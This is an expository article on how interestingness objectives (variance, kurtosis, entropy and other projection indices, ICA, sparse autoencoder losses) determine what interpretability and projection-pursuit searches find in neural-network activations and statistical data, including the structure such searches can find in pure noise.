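# How the choice of interestingness objective shapes what interpretability methods find

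## What does it mean to search data for what is interesting?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, using evidence from inside the network. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list a layer computes for one input token (a word or a piece of a word) or one patch of an image. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use as a test case, the main pathway between layers has 768 numbers per token, and larger models have thousands. Training sets the weights that produce these numbers without anyone assigning the numbers meanings, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they represent.

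The 768 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space, so many tokens form a cloud of points. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) built such clouds from three language models, with one million activations for each layer. Finding structure in a cloud that nobody can look at is an old problem in statistics, and many interpretability methods address it, whether or not they are described in statistical terms.

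### Projections and indices

The simplest way to look at a high-dimensional cloud of points is to project it onto one direction. For a unit vector $a$, the projection of each point $x$ is a single number, $a^\top x$, and these numbers can be plotted in a histogram. If the direction is a good one, the histogram may show clumps, gaps or a long tail.

In two dimensions, a person can turn through all the directions and watch the histogram change. Jones and Sibson (1987) point out in *What is Projection Pursuit?* that the histogram still changes smoothly in higher dimensions, but the space of directions becomes too large to explore. In steps of 10 degrees, roughly 18 directions cover the plane. The same grid needs $18^9$, or about 200 billion, directions in ten dimensions, and in 768 dimensions the count has more than 900 digits.

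So a machine has to choose which directions a person sees, and for that it needs a score. Projection pursuit, a technique that Friedman and Tukey named in 1974, consists of the numerical search

$$\max_{\|a\|=1} I(a), \qquad I(a) = H(a^\top X),$$

where $X$ holds the data, one column per point, and $H$ assigns a number to any one-dimensional sample. The function $I$ is the projection index. The search starts at some direction, works out which small turn raises the index fastest, takes it, and repeats until no small turn helps. Different starting directions can end at different peaks, and each peak is a candidate view of the data. All the judgement about what counts as interesting sits in $H$.

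The most familiar choice of $H$ is variance, and it gives principal component analysis (PCA). If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the data, the index is

$$I(a) = a^\top S a.$$

Maximising the variance $a^\top S a$, where $S$ is the covariance matrix, under the constraint $a^\top a = 1$ leads to the equation $Sa = \lambda a$. The candidate directions are therefore the eigenvectors of $S$, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Repeating the search at right angles to the directions already found gives the second component, the third, and so on. PCA differs from other projection pursuit methods only in that it uses linear algebra instead of a numerical search. *Projection Pursuit* (Huber, 1985), a survey of the field, also counts principal components as part of the subject.

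Jones and Sibson call PCA "something of a blunt instrument". It works when the directions of large variation are also the directions with structure, which isn't guaranteed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures the variance at one layer along a "truth direction", the direction a simple classifier uses to separate true statements from false ones. In five of nine tasks, the truth direction held about 1% or less of the variance, while some perpendicular direction held between 28% and 43%. In those tasks, someone reading down a list of principal components would have little reason to stop at the truth direction. In two other tasks, though, it held more variance than any perpendicular direction, so variance is an unreliable guide here but not a useless one.

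### Two clusters among eight noise variables

*Projection Pursuit*, a reference article by the statistician Werner Stuetzle, gives a small example. It starts with points in a plane that form two clearly separate clusters. Each point then gets eight more coordinates of pure noise, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and variance one), and the ten-dimensional cloud is rotated into a random orientation. The clusters remain because a rotation doesn't change the distances between points, but the plane that contains them no longer lines up with any of the ten measured variables.

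Stuetzle inspected the scatterplots for all 45 pairs of the ten variables, and none of them shows the clusters. A plot of the two largest principal components does not show them either.

The approach that works has two steps. The first is whitening, also called sphering, which recentres and rescales the data:

$$z = S^{-1/2}(x - \bar{x}).$$

After whitening, every direction has variance one and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. The variance index therefore equals one for every $a$, so PCA can no longer rank directions, and any structure a search still finds must be of some other kind. The second step is to maximise an index of non-Gaussianity. Stuetzle used the "holes" index, which is high for projections with few points in the middle, and the resulting plane shows both clusters clearly. Many other such indices exist, and they do not all give the same structure the highest score.

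Stuetzle gives two reasons for treating the Gaussian as the least interesting distribution. First, if the whole data cloud is Gaussian, its mean and covariance describe it completely and every projection of it is also Gaussian, so a search should find nothing. Second, a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman shows that, under suitable conditions, most projections of most high-dimensional data look roughly Gaussian, so a projection that does not is at least unusual. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, add an argument from information theory that the Gaussian is the least structured of all distributions with a given variance because it has the highest entropy.

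A common measure of distance from the Gaussian is excess kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \frac{E[(y-\bar{y})^4]}{\left(E[(y-\bar{y})^2]\right)^2} - 3.$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian. It uses fourth powers, which give extreme values great weight, so a projection scores high if it is near zero for most points and large for a few. A variable that equals one on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. Two tight clusters of equal size have an excess kurtosis close to $-2$, the lowest possible value. A search for the highest kurtosis would therefore miss Stuetzle's clusters, while a search for the largest absolute excess kurtosis could find them.

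Kurtosis also explains why the 45 plots fail. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables (in the unnormalised form, which agrees with the formula above when the variance is one) is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by $w$ multiplies its kurtosis by $w^4$. Gaussian noise contributes nothing, so a direction with weight $w$ on the clustered variable scores $-2w^4$. If the rotation spreads that variable evenly over ten axes, then $w^2 = 1/10$ and each axis scores $-0.02$. The best direction within a scatterplot of two such axes scores $-0.08$, compared with $-2$ for the clustered variable's own direction. In 768 dimensions, the same even spread would leave each axis with about $-0.000003$, so reading a network's coordinates one at a time can miss structure that is strong along some slanted direction.

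PCA can sometimes find interesting structure. Stuetzle also analyses six measurements on each of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes, and the first two principal components separate the genuine notes from the forgeries. With an index of non-Gaussianity, computed without the labels, the forgeries also seem to fall into two groups, which the principal components had not shown.

### Independent components, sparse dictionaries and superposition

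Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from a story about where the data came from. Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different mixture of the two voices. In symbols $x = As$, where the sources $s$ are statistically independent and both $s$ and the mixing matrix $A$ are unknown. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian projections should be the sources themselves. On whitened data $z$, a standard version of the objective is

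$$\max_{WW^\top = I} \ \sum_j \big(E[G(w_j^\top z)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u,$$

where the $w_j$ are the rows of $W$ and $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Each term measures how far one projection is from Gaussian.

This is projection pursuit with a particular index and a constraint that keeps the components uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and Oja note that the maximisation recovers the sources if the mixing model is true, but otherwise returns only the most non-Gaussian directions. The output looks alike in both cases. A model is identifiable if it picks out a single answer from the data, and ICA is identifiable only if at most one source is Gaussian.

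PCA and ordinary ICA return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. A sparse dictionary can hold many more. The idea, which came out of neuroscience and signal processing in the 1990s, is to write each activation $h$ as

$$h \approx Dz \quad \text{with } \|z\|_0 \text{ small},$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, $z$ now stands for the coefficients, and $\|z\|_0$, or L0, counts how many of them are not zero. Thousands of directions may be available, but only a handful combine to describe any one activation.

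A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder computes the coefficients in one pass, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$ with a simple nonlinearity $\sigma$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them. In the basic version, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training minimises

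$$E\big[\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big].$$

The sum of absolute values $\|z\|_1$ replaces L0 because L0 has zero gradient almost everywhere and so can't guide training. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to models such as Pythia-70M, and many variants have followed. An SAE's objective scores a whole dictionary at once rather than individual directions, but like a projection index, it determines which directions the analyst sees. We call any quantity that does this an "interestingness objective".

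A latent is a unit of an SAE together with the direction it writes. The literature often calls latents "features", which blurs the distinction between something a method produces and a feature in the stricter sense, which is a property that the network itself represents and may use.

Researchers look for more directions than dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Some overlap is then unavoidable, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, because a space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on with strength 1, measuring along either of the others gives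 $-0.5$, and a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero removes this error. When two are on together with strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if features are rarely active at the same time, which is why this literature discusses superposition and sparsity together.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that neurons which respond to several unrelated things do not prove it, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable directions even where no superposition exists. Individual neurons may also be more useful for interpretation than the argument for SAEs usually assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of a model's MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) are as sparse a basis as SAEs.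 The network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the neurons are not arbitrary axes. Projection pursuit cannot use this information, because Jones and Sibson built their indices to ignore the choice of axes, which is sensible only when the axes carry no special meaning.

### Unusual, interpretable, used

When a search returns a direction with a high score, a researcher might easily make three different claims about it: that it is statistically unusual, that people can interpret it, and that the network uses it.

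Unusualness is measured against a baseline. Liu and Han computed the excess kurtosis of 32,768 random directions per layer and found values close to zero. Directions from public SAEs scored clearly higher, and ICA directions higher still. The ICA result mostly confirms that the fit worked, since ICA maximises non-Gaussianity. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained on kurtosis, although a penalty that keeps most latents inactive most of the time would be expected to favour heavy tails.

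Interpretability also needs a person, or a model standing in for one, to interpret what the search finds. For 150 randomly chosen ICA components, Liu and Han's annotators proposed a label from the strongest examples and tested it on new sentences. One component responded to the word "after". In a sentence about going out to play after homework, replacing "after" with "when" changed its score from $-22.4$ to $-1.0$. The annotators gave 127 of the 150 labels high confidence and could not settle on a reliable label for 8. Components with higher kurtosis may be easier to label because they tended to need less surrounding text to activate, and a pattern of a word or two is easy to spot in a list of examples. But this is only a tendency, and Jones and Sibson had already warned that some highly non-Gaussian projections do little to help people understand the data. The two groups of forged banknotes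 are a milder case, because the plot shows the groups but not whether they reflect two forgers, two presses or something else.

To say that a model uses a feature is to make a claim about the feature's effects downstream. A mechanism, here, is a part of the computation that changes the output in the way the explanation predicts when it is altered. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked SAE latents by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers. In one example, Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely moved that probability, while switching off the latent in 23rd place raised it to 0.403. The top-ranked latent had the smaller effect even though switching it off changed the activation four times as much.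 Guo and colleagues picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such reversals happen.

If the activations in a sample never vary along some direction, two networks could give identical outputs on every observed activation and still respond quite differently to a change along that direction. Every correlation, ranking or probe computed from the sample would be the same for both. Observation alone therefore cannot determine the effect of an intervention unless one assumes something about how the network responds. With access to the network, one can compute or measure the effect.

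A readable label does not reliably indicate how a latent affects a model's output. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how interventions on SAE latents change a model's output scores and found that few latents have a consistent effect along a single direction, and that some with clear descriptions have weak or unexpected effects. Conversely, Barez and colleagues allow that a network may rely on concepts that have no natural description in human terms.

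Variance, kurtosis and the basic SAE loss are functions of the activations at one layer. None of them measures what the rest of the network does with those activations or whether a person could understand the result. A high score is direct evidence only that a direction is unusual in the way the objective measures, and even that requires a comparison with what the same search would find in noise. Claiming that the network uses the direction, or that a person can understand it, requires an assumption about the data or a separate test. For each objective, we therefore need to ask which of these three claims it can support and what must be true of the network for it to do so.

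## Does the choice of index change what is found?

Friedman and Tukey based their 1974 index on a habit of the people who used their display system. Researchers who could turn a data cloud by hand tended to stop at views where many points lay very close together while the cloud as a whole stayed spread out. The index expresses this as the product of a spread $s(a)$ and a local density $d(a)$:

$$I(a) = s(a)\,d(a), \qquad d(a) = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} g_h\big(|a^\top x_n - a^\top x_m|\big).$$

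The spread term measures how widely the projected points scatter, while limiting the influence of outliers. The density term gives each pair of projected points a score $g_h(r)$, which is high when the distance $r$ between them is small and zero when $r$ is greater than $h$. One simple choice is $g_h(r) = h - r$ for $r < h$. A wide cloud with many close pairs seems likely to contain clusters, and Jones and Sibson describe the index as designed to reveal clustering.

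Their analysis showed that it measures something broader. Whitening already fixes the spread, so the density term does the work. Adding up the scores of one point's neighbours gives an estimate, up to a constant, of how dense the data are at that point. Summing over all the points then averages the density over the data, and in a large sample the result approaches a multiple of $\int f(z)^2\,dz$, where $f$ is the density of the projection. Hodges and Lehmann had proved in 1956 that, among densities with mean zero and variance one, this integral is smallest for a parabola,

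$$f(z) = \frac{3}{20\sqrt5}\,(5 - z^2) \quad \text{for } |z| \le \sqrt5.$$

A high score therefore means that a projection is far from parabolic. Clusters can cause this, but so can other shapes. The integral is about 0.268 for the parabola, 0.282 for a Gaussian and 0.289 for a flat distribution, so the index ranks a flat histogram above a bell curve even though neither contains a cluster.

Tukey objected to this account in the discussion printed with the paper. He and Friedman had started from particle-physics data whose points lay near three rods, and they wanted views in which one rod collapsed into a compact pile. He wrote that they were looking for "clottedness" rather than clustering. Jones and Sibson dismissed the objection as semantics. The two descriptions are compatible, because tight piles of points give the highest values of $\int f^2$ and the parabola gives the lowest. Another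 discussant, F. H. C. Marriott, made the general point that knowing what minimises an index is a poor guide to what maximises it.

### The Gaussian as the standard of dullness

A parabola is an odd choice for the least interesting shape, so Jones and Sibson replaced $\int f^2$ with the entropy index $\int f \log f$. If $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, then $\log\varphi(z) = -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 z^2$, and for any $f$ with mean zero and variance one,

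$$\int f\log f = \int f\log\frac{f}{\varphi} \;-\; \tfrac12\log(2\pi e).$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $f$ is from $\varphi$. It is zero if $f$ is Gaussian and positive otherwise. Maximising the entropy index therefore maximises this distance from the Gaussian. Huber (*Projection Pursuit*) arrived at the same index independently.

The entropy index is slow to compute because each new direction needs a new estimate of the density. Jones and Sibson therefore derived an approximation. Suppose that $f = \varphi(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and leaves the mean and variance unchanged. Expanding the logarithm gives $\int f\log(f/\varphi) \approx \tfrac12\int\varphi\,\varepsilon^2$. To fourth order, $\varepsilon$ depends only on the skewness $\kappa_3$, which measures lopsidedness, and the excess kurtosis $\kappa_4$:

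$$\varepsilon(z) \approx \frac{\kappa_3}{6}(z^3-3z) + \frac{\kappa_4}{24}(z^4-6z^2+3).$$

Under a Gaussian the two polynomials are uncorrelated, and their squares average 6 and 24. The index becomes

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\kappa_3^2}{6}+\frac{\kappa_4^2}{24}\right) = \frac{1}{12}\left(\kappa_3^2+\tfrac14\kappa_4^2\right).$$

This moment index needs only the third and fourth moments of the data, which a computer can calculate once and reuse for every direction. This saves computation only when there are few variables, because the number of distinct fourth moments grows from 715 with ten variables to about 15 billion with 768. A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes a nearly Gaussian projection, while the search is for the least Gaussian one. Jones and Sibson acknowledged this and relied on the index working well in practice.

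*Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit* (Cook, Buja and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the Diaconis–Freedman theorem, the usual argument for treating non-Gaussian views as interesting, with one point at each corner of a cube. In three dimensions, almost every view shows the regular arrangement. In nine dimensions, almost every view looks close to Gaussian, and an index of non-Gaussianity picks out the few that still reveal the cube. The theorem does not apply to samples from a multivariate Cauchy distribution, because its tails are too heavy. Views of these samples do not become more Gaussian as the dimension grows, so a view isn't special just because it is non-Gaussian, and the same index doesn't help.

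J. C. Gower, who opened the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, raised a different objection. He largely accepted that the Gaussian is uninteresting, but he thought the same of a uniform distribution, and perhaps of any distribution with a single peak. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of $-1.2$, the same as two equal Gaussian groups whose centres lie 3.7 within-group standard deviations apart. An index based on kurtosis therefore scores the two equally, though most people would see two clusters in the Gaussian groups and little of interest in the uniform distribution. Gower suggested that different kinds of pattern may need different criteria.

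### Three species of beetle

Jones and Sibson tested the entropy index on six measurements from each of 74 male flea beetles of three species, A, B and C. The search did not use the species labels, which they added to the plots afterwards. They also computed the index for a direction that separates all three species, which a standard method had found using the labels. With the smoothing they used, a Gaussian projection would score about $-1.50$.

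| View of the beetle data | Entropy index |
|---|---|
| Species C apart from A and B | $-1.32$ |
| Species B apart from A and C | $-1.35$ |
| Species A apart from B and C, less cleanly | $-1.41$ |
| All three species apart (found with the labels) | $-1.43$ |
| A view the authors called of little interest | $-1.43$ |
| Two possible outliers | $-1.45$ |

The view a biologist would most want gets the same index score as one that shows almost nothing, and it isn't near a local peak of the index. Jones and Sibson explain that a split of roughly 2:1 is further from Gaussian than a 1:1:1 split.

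Gower's geometry makes this precise. Take three tight groups of equal size. Whitening puts them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, whatever triangle they formed before. In a view at angle $\theta$ within the plane of the triangle, the groups land at $\sqrt2\cos\theta$, $\sqrt2\cos(\theta+120^\circ)$ and $\sqrt2\cos(\theta+240^\circ)$, which gives

$$\kappa_4 = -1.5 \ \text{ for every } \theta, \qquad \kappa_3 = \frac{\cos 3\theta}{\sqrt2}.$$

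Kurtosis is the same for every view, so only skewness distinguishes them. Skewness is largest when two of the three groups fall on top of each other and zero when all three are evenly spaced. The moment index is therefore higher for the two-way split (0.089) than for the three-way split (0.047).

The entropy index has the same preference for a more general reason. For well-separated groups with shares $\pi_k$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group,

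$$\int f\log f \approx \sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k - \tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2).$$

The sum is $-0.64$ for shares of 2:1 and $-1.10$ for shares of 1:1:1. If $\sigma$ is the same in both views, making two groups coincide always raises the score, because it concentrates the data in fewer places.

Measures of non-Gaussianity can disagree about which view is most interesting. In his doctoral thesis, J. Rodney Jee compared several indices on a theoretical mixture of three equal groups in a plane, so sampling and smoothing could not affect the results. Fisher information, $\int (f')^2/f$, was highest at the view with three peaks, while the entropy index was lowest there, even though both indices take their minimum at the Gaussian among distributions of a given variance. Jones and Sibson wondered whether the advantage of Fisher information would hold in real samples, where the slope of a density is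 hard to estimate.

They also had a good reply on the beetles. The index has several local peaks, each splitting off a different species, so an analyst who checked every peak would find all three. Searching for a plane instead of a line also separated the species clearly, in a view close to the best one available with labels. The problem is therefore mainly with the ranking, because someone who looked only at the highest-scoring direction would conclude that there are two kinds of beetle.

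### Three groups that the moment index cannot see

Marriott constructed a case where patience does not help. Place three Gaussian groups at equal distances along a line and give the middle one four times the weight of each of the others. Ignore the scatter within groups for now and let the centres be at $-\sqrt3$, $0$ and $\sqrt3$, with probabilities $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac46$ and $\tfrac16$. Then

$$E[y^2] = \tfrac13\cdot 3 = 1, \qquad E[y^4] = \tfrac13\cdot 9 = 3, \qquad \kappa_4 = 3 - 3 = 0.$$

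The third and fifth cumulants (from the series that includes variance, skewness and kurtosis) are zero by symmetry. Adding the Gaussian scatter back changes only the variance, because the higher cumulants add, as kurtosis does, and those of a Gaussian are zero.

Every other projection is a scaled copy of the three-group variable plus Gaussian noise, so by the same additivity its third and fourth cumulants are also zero. The moment index is therefore exactly zero in every direction, and the search has no gradient to follow, however far apart the groups are and however much data there is. An index with sixth-order terms would respond, because the sixth cumulant of the three centres is $-6$, so Marriott's conclusion that no criterion based on moments could find the groups is slightly too strong. The $\log\cosh$ objective of ICA also responds, but only weakly. It gives three tight groups in these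 proportions about a tenth of the score it gives two tight groups of equal size.

Jones and Sibson argued that real data rarely combine small third and fourth cumulants with large higher ones. Marriott answered that this holds for smooth, single-peaked data but not for mixtures. An exact 1:4:1 ratio is a special case, but the index remains small for ratios near it. He noted that adding more of the middle species to the beetle data would make the three groups easier to see but would lower any moment criterion.

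### Rare features and balanced features

The same algebra applies to the simplest picture of a feature in a neural network, a variable that is on with probability $p$ and off otherwise. Its skewness and excess kurtosis are

$$\kappa_3 = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \kappa_4 = \frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

| Probability of being on | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Moment index |
|---|---|---|---|
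| 0.001 | 31.6 | 995 | 20,700 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 95 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.211 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $-2$ | 0.08 |

The excess kurtosis of a rare feature is close to $1/p$, so a feature that is ten times rarer scores about ten times higher. A feature that is on about 21% of the time scores zero, and one that is on half the time gets the lowest possible score. Suppose a language model had one on-off feature for an unusual surname and another for whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Kurtosis would rank the surname feature far above the plural one, regardless of how the network used them. Two other discussants, D. L. Banks and G. A. Young, suggested that the most interesting projection puts half the data at one point and half at another, a projection that a search for high kurtosis would rank last.

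The absolute value of kurtosis and the moment index also rank the balanced feature far below the rare one, but the entropy index can reverse the order. Suppose two features each shift the projection by ten standard deviations of background noise, and one is on 1% of the time and the other 50% of the time. After rescaling to unit variance, the moment index is about 12.5 for the rare feature and 0.07 for the balanced one. The entropy index, which measures divergence from a Gaussian, is about 0.29 for the rare feature and 0.94 for the balanced one. The moment index is meant to approximate this divergence and save computing time, but the approximation fails here because both projections are far from Gaussian.

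The blind spot at 21% remains when the data are noisy. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2021) considers two Gaussian groups with the same internal scatter. If the smaller group holds a share of $\tfrac12 - 1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 21%, the excess kurtosis is zero in every direction. Below that share, the direction that best separates the groups has the highest kurtosis of all directions, and above it the lowest. Skewness fails only when the groups are equal in size. Away from these points, both indices converge on the direction that linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for labelled data, would choose, so in this model the choice of index affects how much data the search needs but not which direction it finds.

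The amount of data needed can differ greatly between indices. For groups five standard deviations apart, with 10% of the data in the smaller one, the paper's formulas imply that skewness needs about twice as many points as the labelled method for the same accuracy, and kurtosis about five times as many. For equal groups at the same distance, kurtosis needs about 1.9 times as many points as the labelled method, and skewness never succeeds. Radojičić and colleagues recommend combining the squares of the two, with a weight of 0.8 on skewness and 0.2 on kurtosis, the same 4:1 balance as in Jones and Sibson's moment index. In theory, this combination finds two Gaussian groups at any mixing share, but in their simulations it gave weak results in small samples when the smaller group held close to 21% of the data. The guarantee does not cover Marriott's example, which has three groups.

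Accuracy also depends on how the skewness is summarised. *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness* (Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta, 2025) compares several estimators of the same separating direction. In large samples, two of them are exactly as accurate as a direct search for the highest skewness. A third compresses all the third moments into a single vector, and its error has an extra term that grows with the number of dimensions. In the 10% example above, with ten dimensions, its variance is more than eleven times that of the others.

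### Many indices on the same data

Most data are more complex than two Gaussian groups, and on such data the indices find different structure. The particle-physics data that Friedman and Tukey used, with 500 collisions and seven measurements each, became a standard test. Their index found a view in which the points form a Z. Jee's search with Fisher information found a triangle with extra points at its corners. Cook and colleagues then ran two indices built to detect particular shapes. The "holes" index, which had found Stuetzle's two clusters, showed the triangle with two arms attached. The "central mass" index, which is high when many points lie near the centre, showed more arms and three stray points. By marking the points in each view and following them as the projection turned, the team worked out that the data form a flat triangle with two arms at each corner, a shape that no single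 view had shown in full.

The informative view from the holes index was only a local peak, so an analyst who kept only the highest-scoring view would have discarded it. The global peak was not very informative, because the index is in theory highest for points on a circle, and the search returned the view closest to that.

Whitening can also hide structure before any index is computed. Cook and colleagues describe points on a short, wide piece of tube. The hole is easy to see in the original data, but whitening stretches the tube lengthwise and makes the hole less visible. Gower had similarly warned that whitening inflates directions that had held little variation. Whitening is part of the choice of objective, though analysts usually treat it as preparation.

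Some indices differ only in where along the histogram they look. Friedman's Legendre index, from 1987, sends each projected value $y$ to $u = 2\Phi(y) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. If $y$ is Gaussian, $u$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and the index measures the squared distance from uniformity with a series of Legendre polynomials. Changing variables back to $y$ gives

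$$\int_{-1}^{1}\Big(p(u)-\tfrac12\Big)^2du = \frac12\int\frac{(f-\varphi)^2}{\varphi}\,dy,$$

where $p$ is the density of $u$. Dividing by $\varphi$ gives great weight to the tails. A discrepancy three standard deviations from the centre counts 90 times as much as an equal one in the middle. Hall, in *On polynomial-based projection indices for exploratory projection pursuit* (1989), showed that the Legendre method reliably finds the least Gaussian direction only if the data have extremely light tails. His alternative, the Hermite index, uses $\int (f-\varphi)^2$ and weights all positions equally. A later version, the natural Hermite index, multiplies by $\varphi$ and so concentrates on the centre.

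Cook and colleagues found that the Hermite index tends to find views with a hole in the middle, while the Legendre index responds more to skewness. They did not see the Legendre index favor outliers, which is what one would expect and what concerned Hall. In practice these indices keep only a limited number of polynomial terms, and that number matters as much as the weighting.

Three of the same authors had studied this in 1993. Each term in the series is the square of one coefficient, and they tried using the individual coefficients as indices. The lowest-order ones respond to large, simple structure, such as a hole or a lopsided shape, even when the current view is far from the one that shows it best. A search that starts at a random view can therefore move toward that structure. Higher-order ones can pick out intricate structure, but only when the search is already close to it. For practical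 exploration, they preferred the first two coefficients and the simplest indices built from them. They used indices of this family to find previously unseen structure in telephone usage data, and they also gave two cautionary examples in which the search found structure that was not meaningful.

Laa and Cook (2019), in *Using tours to visually investigate properties of new projection pursuit indexes*, call a related property "squintability", meaning how close the view must be to the right one before the structure becomes visible. Some structure is visible from a wide range of angles, but the parallel planes in the output of RANDU, a poor random number generator, appear only when the view is almost exactly right. An analyst can make such structure easier to find by choosing an index that rises well before the search reaches the right view. A good index should also change smoothly as the view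 turns, which rules out some otherwise attractive candidates.

They were interested in curved relationships between two variables, which earlier indices had mostly neglected. They tested seven indices borrowed from other areas of statistics and summarised an earlier comparison of them by Grimm. One, based on fitting smooth curves, copes well with outliers but detects only relationships in which one variable is a function of the other, so it would miss a ring. Another, based on distance correlation, is in principle sensitive to any dependence, yet it took high values only where there was a strong linear correlation. Two indices based on mutual information are more flexible, but they depend on the sample size and often give fairly high values to unrelated variables.

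## How much structure can a search find in pure noise?

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, gave conditions under which most projections look Gaussian. If there are many data points in many dimensions, most of the points are about equally far from the origin, and most pairs of them are nearly at right angles, then projecting the data onto a random direction will almost always give a histogram close to a Gaussian.

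The histogram of the data along a random direction depends mostly on the points' distances from the origin and the angles between them, and little on what the data represent. In a space with a large number of dimensions $d$, a point at distance $r$ from the origin projects onto a random direction at an approximately Gaussian position with variance $r^2/d$. If all the points are equally far from the origin and nearly at right angles to each other, their positions have the same variance and are almost independent, so the histogram looks like a sample from one Gaussian. If the distances differ, the histogram is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. For example, if 1% of the points are ten times as far from the origin as the rest, a typical random direction has an excess kurtosis of about 73.

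The theorem is a good reason to search for non-Gaussian views, but it doesn't show that a view found by searching is real, because it describes most randomly drawn directions and a search is designed to find the exceptions.

### The best of many views

*Projection pursuit for discrete data* (Diaconis and Salzman, 2008) uses data that classify Plato's sentences by whether each of the last five syllables is long or short, which gives 32 possible endings. The *Timaeus* has 762 sentences. Suppose Plato had chosen all their endings by tossing coins. If an analyst splits the 32 endings into two groups of 16 before looking at the data, each group should hold 50% of the sentences, give or take 1.8 percentage points. There are 31 splits that depend on whether the number of long syllables in some chosen set of positions is odd or even, and the most lopsided of these would typically put about 54% of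 the sentences on one side. The most lopsided of all 300 million ways to halve the list would put about 58% on one side, more than four standard errors from an even division. Diaconis and Salzman prove more generally that, for most data sets, even the least uniform split in a limited family is close to uniform, but a rich enough family always contains a split that looks structured.

Directions in a high-dimensional space vary far more than a random sample suggests. In 768 dimensions, the probability that a random direction comes within 60 degrees of a given data point is below $10^{-48}$. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) uses the theorem to derive a lower bound on how long random sampling would take to find a non-Gaussian view, and that time grows exponentially with the dimension. A numerical search can avoid this wait by using the index to choose which direction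 to try next.

### How far noise can be pushed

In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) worked out what a search could find in data with no structure. They drew $n$ points from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and showed that the answer depends on the limit of $d/n$ as both $n$ and $d$ grow.

| Limit of $d/n$ | Histograms that some direction can produce from Gaussian noise |
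|---|---|
| Infinite | Any distribution |
| $\gamma$, above 1 | Any distribution with mean zero and variance below $\gamma - 1$ |
| $\gamma$, between 0 and 1 | Mixtures in which a share $\gamma/L$ of the points has any mean-zero shape with variance below $L-1$, for any $L>1$, and the rest is Gaussian |
| Zero | Only the standard Gaussian |

The table lists the shapes that Bickel and colleagues proved possible for finite ratios, but others may be possible too. They also proved that when $\gamma$ is below 1, the cumulative distribution of a projection differs from the Gaussian one by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\gamma)}$ at any point.

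Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, show how to compute the misleading directions. First choose positions $t_1,\dots,t_n$ whose histogram has the desired shape. A direction $a$ that produces them must satisfy $a^\top x_i = t_i$ for every point, which is $n$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If $d$ is greater than $n$ there are many solutions, and the shortest has a squared length of about

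$$\frac{\sum_i t_i^2}{d-n}.$$

If the shortest solution has length less than one, adding a component perpendicular to all the data points brings its length to exactly one without changing any projection. The bound $\gamma - 1$ comes from requiring the shortest solution to fit inside the unit sphere. If $d$ is smaller than $n$, the same construction works on a subset of $d/L$ points, and the projections of the remaining points form a bell curve because the direction was chosen without regard to them.

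With 768 dimensions and $L = 10$, a search can place 76 noise points in two piles of 38, just inside three standard deviations on either side of the mean, whether there are ten thousand points in total or a million. With ten thousand, the piles make visible bumps, because a Gaussian would put only about nine points within a tenth of a standard deviation of each location. With a million, it would put nearly 900 there, so 38 more would be hard to notice.

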